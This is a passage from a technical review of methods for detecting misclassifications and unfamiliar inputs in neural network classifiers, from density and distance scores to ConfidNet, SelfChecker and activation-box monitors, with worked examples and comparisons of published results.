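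Density models measure this kind of unfamiliarity directly. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, each with its own covariance, and add them up:

$$q(h) = \sum_c q(h \mid c)\, q(c)$$

where $q(c)$ is the frequency of class $c$. A low density means that the network has seen few similar examples. They designed the score for OOD detection and for choosing which new examples to label.

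A two-dimensional example shows how these scores differ. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and form round Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1, centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0). The table gives the scores of three inputs labelled "cat". Its Trust Scores use distances to the cluster centres instead of distances to the nearest examples.

| Position of the input | Ideal softmax confidence | Trust Score | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Density |
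|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), between the clusters | 0.50 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.022 |
| (0, 2), above the cats | >0.99 | 2.2 | 4 | 0.011 |
| (−10, 0), far from both | >0.99 | 1.4 | 100 | about 10⁻²³ |

The first input's label is as likely to be wrong as right, while the second's is almost certainly correct. Softmax and Trust Score correctly rank the second as more reliable. The Mahalanobis score rates the two equally, and the density model rates the first as more normal because both clusters contribute to its density. Softmax gives the third input almost full confidence, and only the Mahalanobis score and the density model clearly flag it.

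Mukhoti and colleagues found the same weakness with ambiguous handwritten digits, whose feature densities overlapped with those of clear digits. They therefore use the density to decide whether an input is familiar, and the softmax output to decide whether a familiar input is ambiguous. The density check can fail if the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, so they train the network in a way that helps preserve distances between inputs.

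### Counting neighbours at every layer

Deep k-nearest neighbours, or DkNN, uses the labels of nearby training examples and ignores how far away they are. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, designed it to give low confidence to predictions that the training data do not support, including predictions on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. At each layer $\lambda$, the algorithm finds the $k$ training examples whose features are most similar to those of the input. For each possible label $j$, it counts the neighbours with a different label and adds up the counts over all layers:

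$$a(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \#\{\text{neighbours at layer } \lambda \text{ whose label is not } j\}$$

It then compares this total with the totals for a separate set of labelled calibration examples, computed with their true labels:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{\#\{\text{calibration examples with a total of at least } a(x, j)\}}{\#\{\text{calibration examples}\}}$$

DkNN predicts the label with the largest $p_j$, and that value is the prediction's credibility. Suppose a network has four layers and $k$ is 75, which gives each input 300 neighbours. If 30 of an input's neighbours have a label other than "7", and 60 of 750 calibration digits have at least 30 neighbours whose labels differ from their own, then $p_7$ is 60/750, or 0.08, which means that few calibration digits fit their own label as badly as this input fits "7".

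When Papernot and McDaniel gave printed letters to a network trained to recognize digits, its average credibility was 6%, while its average softmax confidence was 33%. For networks trained on house numbers and shown CIFAR-10 pictures, the averages were 15% and 52%. They take this as evidence that credibility is better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. But credibility is the share of calibration examples that fit at least as badly as the new input, not the probability that the label is correct. The averages also don't show which score would better separate right predictions from wrong ones.

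On ordinary test images, Papernot and McDaniel plotted accuracy against softmax confidence and against DkNN's credibility score. Confidence matched accuracy more closely but was nearly always above 0.8, while credibility was more spread out. They also looked for images where DkNN's prediction had high credibility but disagreed with the label in the data set. Several of the images they show had a wrong or ambiguous label, such as a 4 labelled "9". Finding such images is useful for cleaning data, but each counts as a confident error when researchers score a monitor.

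### Distances as error monitors

Ramalho and Miranda (2019) tested several of these scores on the same ImageNet classifier in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*. They stored the 1,536 penultimate-layer features of all 1.2 million training pictures and looked up the nearest neighbours of each new picture. The first column of results shows how well each score detected errors on the ImageNet validation set, and the second shows how well it separated correctly classified pictures from pictures of new classes.

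| Score | AUROC for errors | AUROC for new classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.844 | 0.818 |
| Average distance to neighbours | 0.772 | 0.816 |
| Number of neighbours with the predicted label | 0.818 | 0.822 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class | 0.786 | 0.835 |
| Trained combination | 0.862 | 0.846 |

The Mahalanobis distance beat MSP at detecting new classes but was clearly worse at detecting errors. Misclassified pictures were, on average, further from their neighbours than correctly classified ones, but the difference was too small to rank them well. Ramalho and Miranda suggest that many errors happen because the network cannot tell two classes apart, even though the picture lies in a normal part of the feature space. The label count did better than the distances, which fits this explanation because a picture between two classes has neighbours from both.

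The trained combination is a small network that learned to predict errors from MSP, the features of the ten nearest neighbours and whether their labels match the prediction. Its gain of 0.018 over MSP is some evidence that features add information beyond MSP, because a network trained on MSP alone would improve little on MSP's own ranking. However, Ramalho and Miranda did not include a monitor trained on all 1,000 class probabilities, which might have achieved part of the gain without the features.

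Adding a distance to MSP can also make a monitor worse. Gogulapati fitted a logistic regression to predict errors from MSP and the entropy of the softmax output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.924, but fell to 0.881 when he added a third input, the distance from the predicted class's average. He fitted the combination on only 1,000 pictures, 76 of them errors, and the fitting method maximised the likelihood of the error labels, not the quality of the ranking, which is what AUROC measures. Shin and Kim argue more generally that such combinations disappoint because a distance over the whole feature space mostly repeats the separation between classes that MSP already reflects.

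### Uses in current systems

Researchers still use these scores, mostly to detect unfamiliar inputs. *OCCUQ* (2025) applies the density model of Mukhoti and colleagues to networks that predict what occupies each small cube of a three-dimensional scene. *OCCUQ* treats the softmax output as unreliable where the density is low. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, describes the same density method.

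The Mahalanobis distance also has a recent use in robotics. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, monitor vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models plan several movements at a time, and the last hidden layer has a feature vector $h_i$ for each one. There are no classes, so the monitor compares each vector with the mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$ for that position in the plan and takes the largest distance:

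$$s = \max_i \, (h_i-\mu_i)^\top (\Sigma_i + \lambda I)^{-1} (h_i-\mu_i)$$

The small constant $\lambda$ ensures that the inverse exists. The monitor needs the data used to fine-tune the robot model, but no examples of failure.

Seligmann and colleagues compare this distance with a monitor that uses only the robot's output, checking whether its new plan matches the part of its previous plan not yet carried out. They tested two robot models on six real tasks, such as opening a drawer, with about 80 attempts each. By area under the precision-recall curve, the output monitor was better in seven of the twelve cases, the feature distance was better in three, and they tied in two. In one kitchen test, the output monitor scored 0.99 and the distance 0.62. The distance did better in both drawer tests, scoring 0.90 against 0.83 and 0.69 against 0.62.

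The two monitors caught different failures. The output monitor worked well when the robot moved erratically, while the distance was often better when the robot repeated the same unsuccessful action, because its plans then stayed consistent. The distance also tended to give earlier warnings. Raising an alarm whenever either monitor did gave steadier results across tasks, though the combination scored lower than the output monitor alone in five of the twelve cases. The combination can still miss failures that look normal to both monitors, such as when a robot confidently stops or does not follow its instruction.

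## ConfidNet: training a second network to predict errors

Distance scores apply a fixed formula to the features, but a monitor can instead learn from labelled examples which features tend to accompany errors. Corbière, Thome and colleagues built such a monitor, ConfidNet, in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). ConfidNet is a small network that takes a classifier's penultimate-layer features and outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1.

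### The probability of the true class

Because MSP is always the largest class probability, it is often high even when the prediction is wrong. Corbière and colleagues prefer the true class probability (TCP), which is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. TCP equals MSP when the prediction is correct and is lower than MSP when the classifier assigns a higher probability to another class.

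Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.55 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.05 for truck. MSP is 0.55, but TCP is 0.40. If the picture showed a truck and the classifier gave the same probabilities, MSP would still be 0.55, but TCP would be 0.05.

With $K$ classes, two guarantees follow from the fact that the probabilities sum to one:

- If TCP is above 1/2, the prediction is correct, because the other classes share less than 1/2 between them.
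- If TCP is below $1/K$, the prediction is wrong, because the largest of $K$ probabilities is always at least $1/K$.

The dog's TCP of 0.40 lies between 1/3 and 1/2, where neither guarantee applies. A correct prediction with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would have the same TCP. With 100 classes, the range without a guarantee runs from 0.01 to 0.5. But when Corbière and colleagues plotted TCP for a CIFAR-10 network, the values for correct and wrong predictions hardly overlapped. They suggest overconfidence may be the reason, since a network that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong class leaves little for the correct one.

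The paper also defines a ratio, TCP divided by MSP, which is 1 for every correct prediction and below 1 for every error (0.40/0.55, or 0.73, for the dog). This ratio separates the two groups perfectly, but it is harder to learn because all correct predictions share a single target value.

Computing either quantity requires the true label, but a monitor is only needed when the label is unknown. The clean separation is therefore not evidence that a network can predict TCP for new pictures.

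### Learning to predict it

ConfidNet consists of five fully connected layers. It learns by minimising the squared difference between its output $\hat{c}$ and the TCP of each of $N$ labelled examples:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat{c}(x_i) - \text{TCP}(x_i, y_i)\big)^2$$

The training has three stages:

1. The classifier learns its task in the usual way, and its weights then stay fixed.
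2. ConfidNet's own layers learn to predict TCP from the classifier's penultimate features.
3. A copy of the classifier's encoder, the part that computes the features, trains further together with ConfidNet's layers. The original encoder stays unchanged, so the classifier's predictions do too.

In the third stage, Corbière and colleagues lower the learning rate and turn off dropout so that the copied encoder does not deviate too much from the original. Once trained, the monitor requires a separate pass through the copied encoder, which roughly doubles the computation.

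Squared error shows what ConfidNet can learn at best in the second stage. A network trained this way approaches the average target among inputs with the same features. If a fraction $q_k$ of the inputs with features $h$ belong to class $k$, and the classifier gives that class probability $p_k$, the best possible output is

$$c^*(h) = \sum_k q_k(h)\,p_k(h)$$

If the classifier's probabilities match the real fractions of each class among inputs with the same features, ConfidNet's best output for the dog picture is 0.55² + 0.40² + 0.05², or 0.465. This number depends only on the softmax output, so the features help only where the probabilities are wrong. If 20% of the inputs with these features were cats, 70% dogs and 10% trucks, the best output would fall to 0.395, and ConfidNet could learn to output lower confidence for a combination of features that the classifier handles badly.

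### How much ConfidNet gained

Corbière and colleagues tested ConfidNet on five image classifiers and on SegNet, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of the street scenes in CamVid. The table compares ConfidNet with MSP by AUPR for errors and by AUROC.

| Data and classifier | AUPR, MSP | AUPR, ConfidNet | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.377 | 0.574 | 0.971 | 0.978 |
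| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 0.482 | 0.507 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.454 | 0.499 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.720 | 0.737 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 0.485 | 0.505 | 0.844 | 0.850 |

ConfidNet was better than MSP in every row, and by these two measures it also beat Trust Score and Monte Carlo dropout. But apart from AUPR on MNIST, the gains were small. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 92.2% accurate, so it made about 781 errors on 10,000 test images. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions, MSP also accepts about 371 of those errors, and ConfidNet about 351.

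In a longer paper, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) averaged the image results over five runs. ConfidNet again had the best AUROC on all five classifiers. MSP's AUPR on the simplest MNIST network was 0.47, compared with 0.38 in the earlier paper, which reduced ConfidNet's largest gain from 0.20 to 0.12. On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout had a better AURC than ConfidNet (0.101 against 0.108). Jaeger and colleagues later found the same pattern.

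The five-run results also suggest where the gains came from. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had an AUPR of 0.713 after the second stage, the same as MSP. Training the copied encoder raised it to 0.736, so the whole gain came from new features learned for the monitor rather than those the classifier already had. With the small convolutional network for MNIST, most of the gain came from the classifier's original features, which raised AUPR from 0.361 to 0.445. Training the copied encoder added only another 0.009.

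### Too few errors to learn from

ConfidNet needs examples of the classifier's errors, but an accurate classifier makes few errors on its training data. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out ones. The few training errors may also be unusual cases, such as mislabeled images.

Held-out pictures would give more typical errors, but setting them aside for the monitor leaves fewer for the classifier. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data. For CIFAR-100, this tenth was 5,000 pictures with about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the roughly 2,000 in the other 45,000 pictures. AUPR rose slightly, from 0.737 to 0.739. For MNIST, a tenth of the training set is 6,000 digits, and a classifier with 99.1% accuracy gets only about 54 of them wrong. AUPR fell to 0.33 for one MNIST network and 0.34 for the other,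 both lower than with MSP.

Training on TCP partly makes up for the shortage of errors, because correct predictions also carry information. If the classifier gets a picture right with a probability of 0.6, that number gives ConfidNet more information than the label "correct" would. On CIFAR-10, training on TCP gave an AUPR of 0.499, and training on right-or-wrong labels gave 0.480. The ratio of TCP to MSP, which is 1 for every correct prediction, did worse than TCP on CIFAR-10 but better on CamVid, where every pixel is an example and there are many errors. Corbière and colleagues still name the number of training errors as a limitation and suggest creating more by heavily altering the pictures.

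The difficulty can be severe on large data sets. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned copies of ImageNet classifiers as monitors, using all 1.2 million training images. For a vision transformer with 83.9% accuracy, a monitor trained on right-or-wrong labels had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance, and a monitor trained on TCP had an AUROC of 0.60. The TCP monitor rejected none of the errors, but this exaggerates its failure, because Luo and colleagues counted a prediction as rejected only if its score was below $1/K$, which is 0.001 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

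Their own training objective penalizes the monitor more for misjudging the classifier's errors, which are rare, than for misjudging its correct predictions. With the settings they chose for the transformer, the loss can reach 20.0 when an error gets a high score, but at most 2.4 when a correct prediction gets a low score. This raised AUROC to 0.74. At its standard threshold, the monitor rejected 38% of the errors and accepted 88% of the correct predictions. But an AUROC of 0.74 is still modest. The comparison of training objectives on ImageNet did not include MSP, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on the different ImageNet classifier that Ramalho and Miranda tested.

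### Probes on every layer

Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, had already set aside much more data. They divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures into 30,000 for the classifier, 10,000 for the monitor and 10,000 for tuning. The smaller training set lowered the classifier's accuracy from about 92.5% to 90.4%, so it would misclassify roughly 960 of the monitor's 10,000 pictures.

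Their monitor has two levels. At the first level are linear probes, simple classifiers that each predict the picture's class from the features of a single layer $i$:

$$\hat{y}_i = \text{softmax}(W_i h_i + b_i)$$

The second level, the meta-model, takes the ten class scores from each of 17 probes and learns to predict whether the original classifier is right. Training the monitor therefore uses the class labels of its 10,000 pictures twice, once to train the probes and once to mark each of the classifier's predictions as right or wrong. The best meta-model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

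Chen and colleagues also trained the same kind of meta-model on the softmax output alone to measure how much the hidden layers help, a comparison missing from the ConfidNet results. They repeated the experiment after replacing 30% of the labels used for training with random wrong ones, leaving the test labels correct. This lowered the classifier's accuracy to 77.4%. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors.

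| Monitor | Clean training labels | 30% wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Boosted trees on the softmax output | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Boosted trees on all the probes | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Using the hidden layers raised a trained monitor's score by 0.08 over using the output alone when the labels were wrong, but made no difference when they were clean. At a threshold that kept 70% of the correct predictions, 95% of the predictions the probe monitor accepted were right, compared with 87% for MSP.

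An analysis of the boosted trees suggests why. With clean labels, the trees relied mostly on the last layer's two highest class scores, which is close to what MSP measures, but with wrong labels they made almost no use of the last layer and relied on layers 12 to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong labels harm the last layer most because it is directly exposed to them during training, while the earlier features are more robust. Adding a hidden layer to the probes improved their class predictions at many of the early layers but did not improve the monitor.

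### Correcting MSP instead of replacing it

MSP already ranks errors well, so a monitor with few errors to learn from can use it as a starting point. Qiu and Miikkulainen's *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* does this with a method called RED. Each labelled example has a target of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong. RED learns to predict the residual, the target minus MSP. An error with an MSP of 0.9 has a residual of −0.9, and a correct prediction with an MSP of 0.6 has a residual of +0.4.

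A Gaussian process then predicts the residual of a new example from the residuals of examples with similar inputs and similar softmax outputs. If a new prediction has an MSP of 0.8 and the predicted residual is −0.3, its final score is 0.5. For an example unlike any in the training data, the predicted residual is close to zero, so the score stays close to MSP. The Gaussian process also gives a variance, which is high for such examples and can help detect them.

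RED needs right-or-wrong labels for the classifier's training and validation data, including at least one error. Qiu and Miikkulainen tested it on 125 data sets from the UCI repository. RED was significantly better than MSP on 87 data sets and significantly worse on none when measured by average precision for errors, which is closely related to AUPR. It was better on 61 and worse on one when measured by AUROC. The improvement was largest where the data contained few errors or the classifier was very accurate. ConfidNet did poorly in the same test, with an average rank of 6.1 among eight monitors, compared with 2.9 for MSP and 1.4 for RED.

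RED compared raw inputs and softmax outputs, so its gains are not evidence for hidden features. In further tests on CIFAR images, Qiu and Miikkulainen gave every trained monitor only the classifier's logits. RED raised average precision from MSP's 0.471 to 0.499 with a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, and from 0.718 to 0.734 with a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-100. Without hidden features or a copied encoder, ConfidNet scored 0.458 and 0.721, so it no longer had a consistent advantage over MSP. This fits with the view that its original gains on these data sets came from features and not merely from training, although the two papers used different classifiers.

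### Learning which classes get confused

Relative Uncertainty, the detector from *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, also learns from right and wrong predictions, but it uses only the softmax output. Its uncertainty score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

where $d_{ij}$ measures how suspicious it is for the classifier to divide its probability between classes $i$ and $j$. These weights require no gradual training. For each pair of different classes, the method averages $p_i p_j$ over the wrong predictions and over the correct ones, and sets

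$$d_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\; \lambda\,E[p_i p_j \mid \text{wrong}] - (1-\lambda)\,E[p_i p_j \mid \text{correct}]\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ balances the two groups, and $d_{ii}$ is zero. If every other weight were 1, the score would be $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, the formula that Doctor uses. For the dog picture, this score is 0.535, which is one minus the 0.465 that an ideal ConfidNet would output if the classifier's probabilities were accurate.

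Suppose the classifier often confuses cats with dogs, so that this pair has a weight of 1 and the other two pairs have weights of 0.1. The dog picture, with probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.05 for truck, gets a score of 0.45. If the probabilities for dog and truck were swapped, the score would fall to 0.10, but MSP and Doctor's score would not change.

The method needs a few hundred to a few thousand labelled examples, which the paper took from the test set and kept separate from the final evaluation. For comparison, the paper used the same examples to train a small network that predicts errors from the classifier's hidden features. The table shows the share of errors each monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct predictions.

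| Classifier and data | MSP | Doctor | Relative Uncertainty | Network on hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7% | 21.5% | 18.3% | 37.3% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9% | 34.9% | 32.7% | 63.3% |

Relative Uncertainty accepted far fewer errors than MSP, but Doctor achieved most of that gain without learning about pairs of classes. Both methods also used a temperature and a small change to the input, tuned on the labelled examples. The advantage appears only at thresholds that accept nearly all correct predictions, since the AUROC values, which measure the whole ranking, were about the same.

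The network trained on hidden features was worse than MSP in all four cases, probably because it had too few errors to learn from. The ResNet-34 is 95.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, so a thousand labelled pictures contain about 46 errors. With 512 input features and two hidden layers of 128 units, the network had more than 80,000 weights to learn, while Relative Uncertainty needs only 45 for ten classes. Missing information can't be the reason, since the penultimate features determine MSP.

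## SelfChecker and activation boxes: watching several layers

Most of the monitors described so far read the output or the last hidden layer, but a network may lose useful information before that point. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) looked for such losses by attaching six small classifiers at different depths of an image network, so that each picture gets six internal predictions as well as the final one. In their main case study, they froze the original network, so its predictions did not change.

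That network, a VGG-16, misclassified 41% of the test pictures in Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For 16% of all test pictures, the final prediction was wrong but at least one internal prediction was right. Across all the networks and data sets tested, at least one internal prediction was right for up to half of the errors. In one case, the first internal classifier recognised a banana, apparently from its overall shape, while the final layer labelled the picture "ice cream".

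The 16% figure depends on knowing the true label, because it counts a picture if any internal prediction was correct. Always picking the correct prediction when there was one would have raised accuracy from 59% to 75%. Kaya and colleagues instead accepted the first prediction whose confidence passed a threshold, which raised accuracy only to 60.4%.

A monitor does not need to know which prediction is right, though. It only has to notice that they disagree. Kaya and colleagues measured disagreement by adding up the differences between the final class probabilities $p$ and the internal ones $p_i$:

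$$\text{confusion} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \lVert p - p_i \rVert_1$$

Compared with the average correct prediction, only 5.5% of the errors had less confusion, while 24% had a higher MSP. This favours the internal predictions, but the two averages may not be equally strict thresholds. If most correct predictions have an MSP close to 1 and a few are much lower, far fewer than half of the correct predictions fall below the average. A fair comparison would set both thresholds to give the same rate of false alarms.

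### How SelfChecker works

Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, built a monitor on this finding. Their system, SelfChecker, does not train a classifier for each layer. It estimates how common the new input's features are among the training examples of each class, using kernel density estimation. This method places a small bell curve on every training example and averages the curves. For a single feature, the density of class $c$ at the value $x$ is

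$$f_c(x) = \frac{1}{mh}\sum_{i=1}^{m} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the values for the training examples of that class, $K$ is the bell curve and $h$ sets its width.

Suppose two training cats have feature values of 1 and 2, two dogs have 5 and 6, and $h$ is 1. For an input with a value of 3, the cat density is 0.148 and the dog density is 0.029, so the layer's inferred class is "cat". Real layers have many features. SelfChecker averages each channel of a convolutional layer over all positions in the picture, drops features that hardly vary, and estimates a density for every class at every layer.

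SelfChecker then compares the inferred classes with the network's prediction and provisionally raises an alarm if at least half of the selected layers disagree with it. In an example from the paper, a network with three convolutional layers labels a handwritten 6 as "1". The inferred classes are 1, 6 and 6, so two of the three differ from the prediction and SelfChecker raises an alarm. For a correctly labelled 3, the inferred classes are 3, 3 and 2, so only one differs and there is no alarm.

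SelfChecker chooses the voting layers separately for each predicted class. It tries every combination of layers on a labelled validation set (65,535 combinations for a 16-layer network) and keeps the one with the best F1 score, which is high only if the monitor catches many errors and most of its alarms are correct.

A second search finds the layers that best identify the true class, and SelfChecker uses these to suggest a label. If the suggestion matches the network's prediction, SelfChecker cancels any alarm from the vote. If the suggestion differs and the vote gave no alarm, SelfChecker raises one. For a ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST, this second check cut false alarms from 323 to 91 and correct alarms only from 402 to 376. Replacing the network's labels with the suggested ones raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points on data sets with ten classes and lowered it by 0.65 points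 on CIFAR-100.

### Correct and false alarms

Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on ten combinations of network and data set, from MNIST to CIFAR-100, and compared it with ConfidNet, Dissector and SelfOracle. Dissector trains a classifier on each of several layers and measures how strongly these classifiers support the final prediction. SelfOracle reconstructs the input and treats a large reconstruction error as a warning. The table gives averages over the ten combinations.

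| Monitor | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.6% | 2.0% | 68.1% |
| Dissector | 60.1% | 7.7% | 57.8% |
| ConfidNet | 54.3% | 4.0% | 59.3% |
| SelfOracle | 10.7% | 5.3% | 10.3% |

SelfChecker caught about as many errors as Dissector and raised roughly a quarter as many false alarms. SelfOracle's poor result is unsurprising, since it was designed for video from self-driving cars. On two steering networks, SelfOracle caught 77% and 81% of the abnormal decisions, but SelfChecker caught 99% and 93%.

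Some of SelfChecker's advantage over ConfidNet may come from better examples of errors rather than from the extra layers. SelfChecker selected its layers using 10,000 validation pictures, while ConfidNet learned from the training pictures, on which the classifier makes few errors, and used the validation pictures only to set its threshold.

The comparison leaves out a threshold on MSP. Xiao and colleagues considered softmax confidence unreliable because 75% of the errors of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 had an MSP above 0.7. But errors can have a high MSP and still rank below most correct predictions. On Corbière and colleagues' VGG-16, which had the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, MSP caught about 52% of the errors while flagging 5% of the correct predictions. On Xiao and colleagues' VGG-16, SelfChecker caught 49% of the errors while flagging only 1.2% of the correct predictions. This rough comparison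 suggests that SelfChecker may improve on MSP, but the networks were trained separately, and a test on the same network would be much stronger evidence.

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of SelfChecker's experiments with the only classifier the SelfChecker team had released, a small CIFAR-10 network. SelfChecker flagged 64.0% of the errors and 3.0% of the correct predictions, close to the original 61.9% and 2.0%. SelfChecker used the most computing resources of the three tools compared. Another of the three, Prophecy, replaces class densities with rules about neuron values, learned from examples of right and wrong predictions. According to *Prophecy* (2025), the tool checks a new input against the rules at every layer and returns "correct", "incorrect" or, in a tie, "uncertain".

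### Drawing boxes around activations

Estimating densities is slow. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) proposes a much simpler check. The algorithm passes the training data through the network and records a layer's activations for every correctly classified example. It then divides each class's activations into clusters of similar vectors, adding clusters until another one brings little improvement. For each cluster, it stores the lowest and highest value of every neuron, and these limits form a box. For a new input, the monitor checks only the boxes of the predicted class and raises an alarm if the activations fall outside all of them.

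Suppose a layer has two neurons, and six correctly classified cat pictures produce activations in two clusters: (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2) in the first, and (7, 6), (8, 8) and (9, 7) in the second. The first cluster's box spans 1 to 3 for both neurons. The second cluster's box spans 7 to 9 for the first neuron and 6 to 8 for the second. The network labels four new pictures "cat", but only one shows a cat.

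| Boxes | Cat at (3.3, 2) | Dog at (3.8, 2) | Truck at (5, 4) | Dog at (8, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | False alarm | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 50% larger | Accepted | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 100% larger | Accepted | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| One box around all six cats | Accepted | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Enlarging the boxes removes the false alarm, but enlarging them too much makes the monitor miss an error. Without clustering, a single box also covers the empty space between the two groups, so the monitor misses the truck as well. On MNIST, with five digits known to the network and five unknown, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to avoid all false alarms.

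No box size would exclude the dog at (8, 7), because it lies at the centre of a box. The network computes features typical of a cat for this dog, which is also why it labels the picture "cat". A box can also contain combinations of values that never occurred in training. For example, the point (3, 3) lies inside the first box, although no cat in the example had a value of 3 on both neurons.

Ambiguous pictures can be especially hard to catch by checking whether their features are familiar. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) tested this with artificial digits that combined two classes, such as a shape between 3 and 8. The training data included similar digits, yet the networks labelled only about half of the ambiguous test digits correctly. One score it tested was the density of the predicted class, estimated much as in SelfChecker but not compared with other classes' densities.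 This score had an AUROC of 0.17 for separating ambiguous digits from ordinary ones, so the ambiguous digits usually scored as more normal. MSP had an AUROC of 0.96.

### Why boxes raise false alarms

A box in a wide layer can reject many ordinary inputs, because a single neuron outside its range is enough for an alarm. Suppose a box contains $n$ training examples and the layer has $d$ neurons that vary independently. A new example of the same kind is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ values of a neuron, so it has a chance of $2/(n+1)$ of being the new lowest or highest. The chance that at least one neuron falls outside its range is

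$$1-\left(1-\frac{2}{n+1}\right)^{d}$$

With 128 neurons, this is 5% for 5,000 examples and 23% for 1,000. Real neurons do not vary independently, so the actual rates will differ, but the calculation shows why clustering has a drawback. More clusters make the boxes tighter but leave fewer examples in each.

Henzinger and colleagues designed the monitor to detect inputs from unknown classes, and they treat failure prediction as a separate, complementary task. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) also measured its effect on a classifier's decisions in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for random ones. On ordinary pictures, cancelling every prediction the monitor flagged lowered the coefficient from 0.96 to 0.64 for German traffic signs and from 0.74 to 0.61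 for CIFAR-10. When they mixed ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with rotated, snowy or foggy ones, the monitor flagged practically all of them. However, they reduced the activations to two dimensions before drawing the boxes, whereas the original method checks every neuron, so their version may have discarded useful information.

An activation-pattern monitor keeps even less detail about activations than a box does. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) explains that such a monitor records only which neurons are active (above zero) and compares the pattern for a new input with those seen in training. The monitor ignores how strongly a neuron responds, so activations of (0.1, 0) and (9, 0) give the same pattern. Storing the patterns can still take a lot of memory, and Henzinger and colleagues ran out when they tried one of these monitors on a layer with 84 neurons.

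*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the box monitor that gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. It counts how many limits an input exceeds in each box of the predicted class and takes the smallest count. In the example above, the cat at (3.3, 2) would score 1 and the truck at (5, 4) would score 2. The method combines the last hidden layer with several convolutional layers, recording each channel's lowest value, highest value and the share of positions where it is active. The score makes it possible to compute AUROC, but Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the method on out-of-distribution detection, not misclassification.

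### Spectral drift between layers

Another approach looks at how activations change from one layer to the next. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan J (2026) treats the activations at each layer as a signal and breaks it down into frequencies with a short-time Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}$. Spectral drift is the distance between the results for consecutive layers:

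$$D_k = \lVert \mathcal{F}(A_k) - \mathcal{F}(A_{k+1}) \rVert_2$$

where $A_k$ stands for the activations at layer $k$. The hypothesis is that errors disturb the normal progression through the network, so that wrong predictions have more drift.

On 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, drift averaged 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for correct ones. These averages were only 0.16 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55 if drift follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. The difference was statistically significant, but with so many pictures, even a difference too small to be useful for detection can be significant.

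Arunan J also trained a detector on frequency features, wavelets (another way of breaking a signal into scales) and simple statistics from five points in a ResNet-50. Over three training runs with different random seeds, its average AUROC was 79.0%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, while the confidence-based baselines scored between 50% and 56%. The three runs scored 90.9%, 50.0% (no better than chance) and 96.2%. A standard 95% confidence interval for the average extends from about 16% to beyond 100%, so three runs are not enough to establish that the method works reliably.

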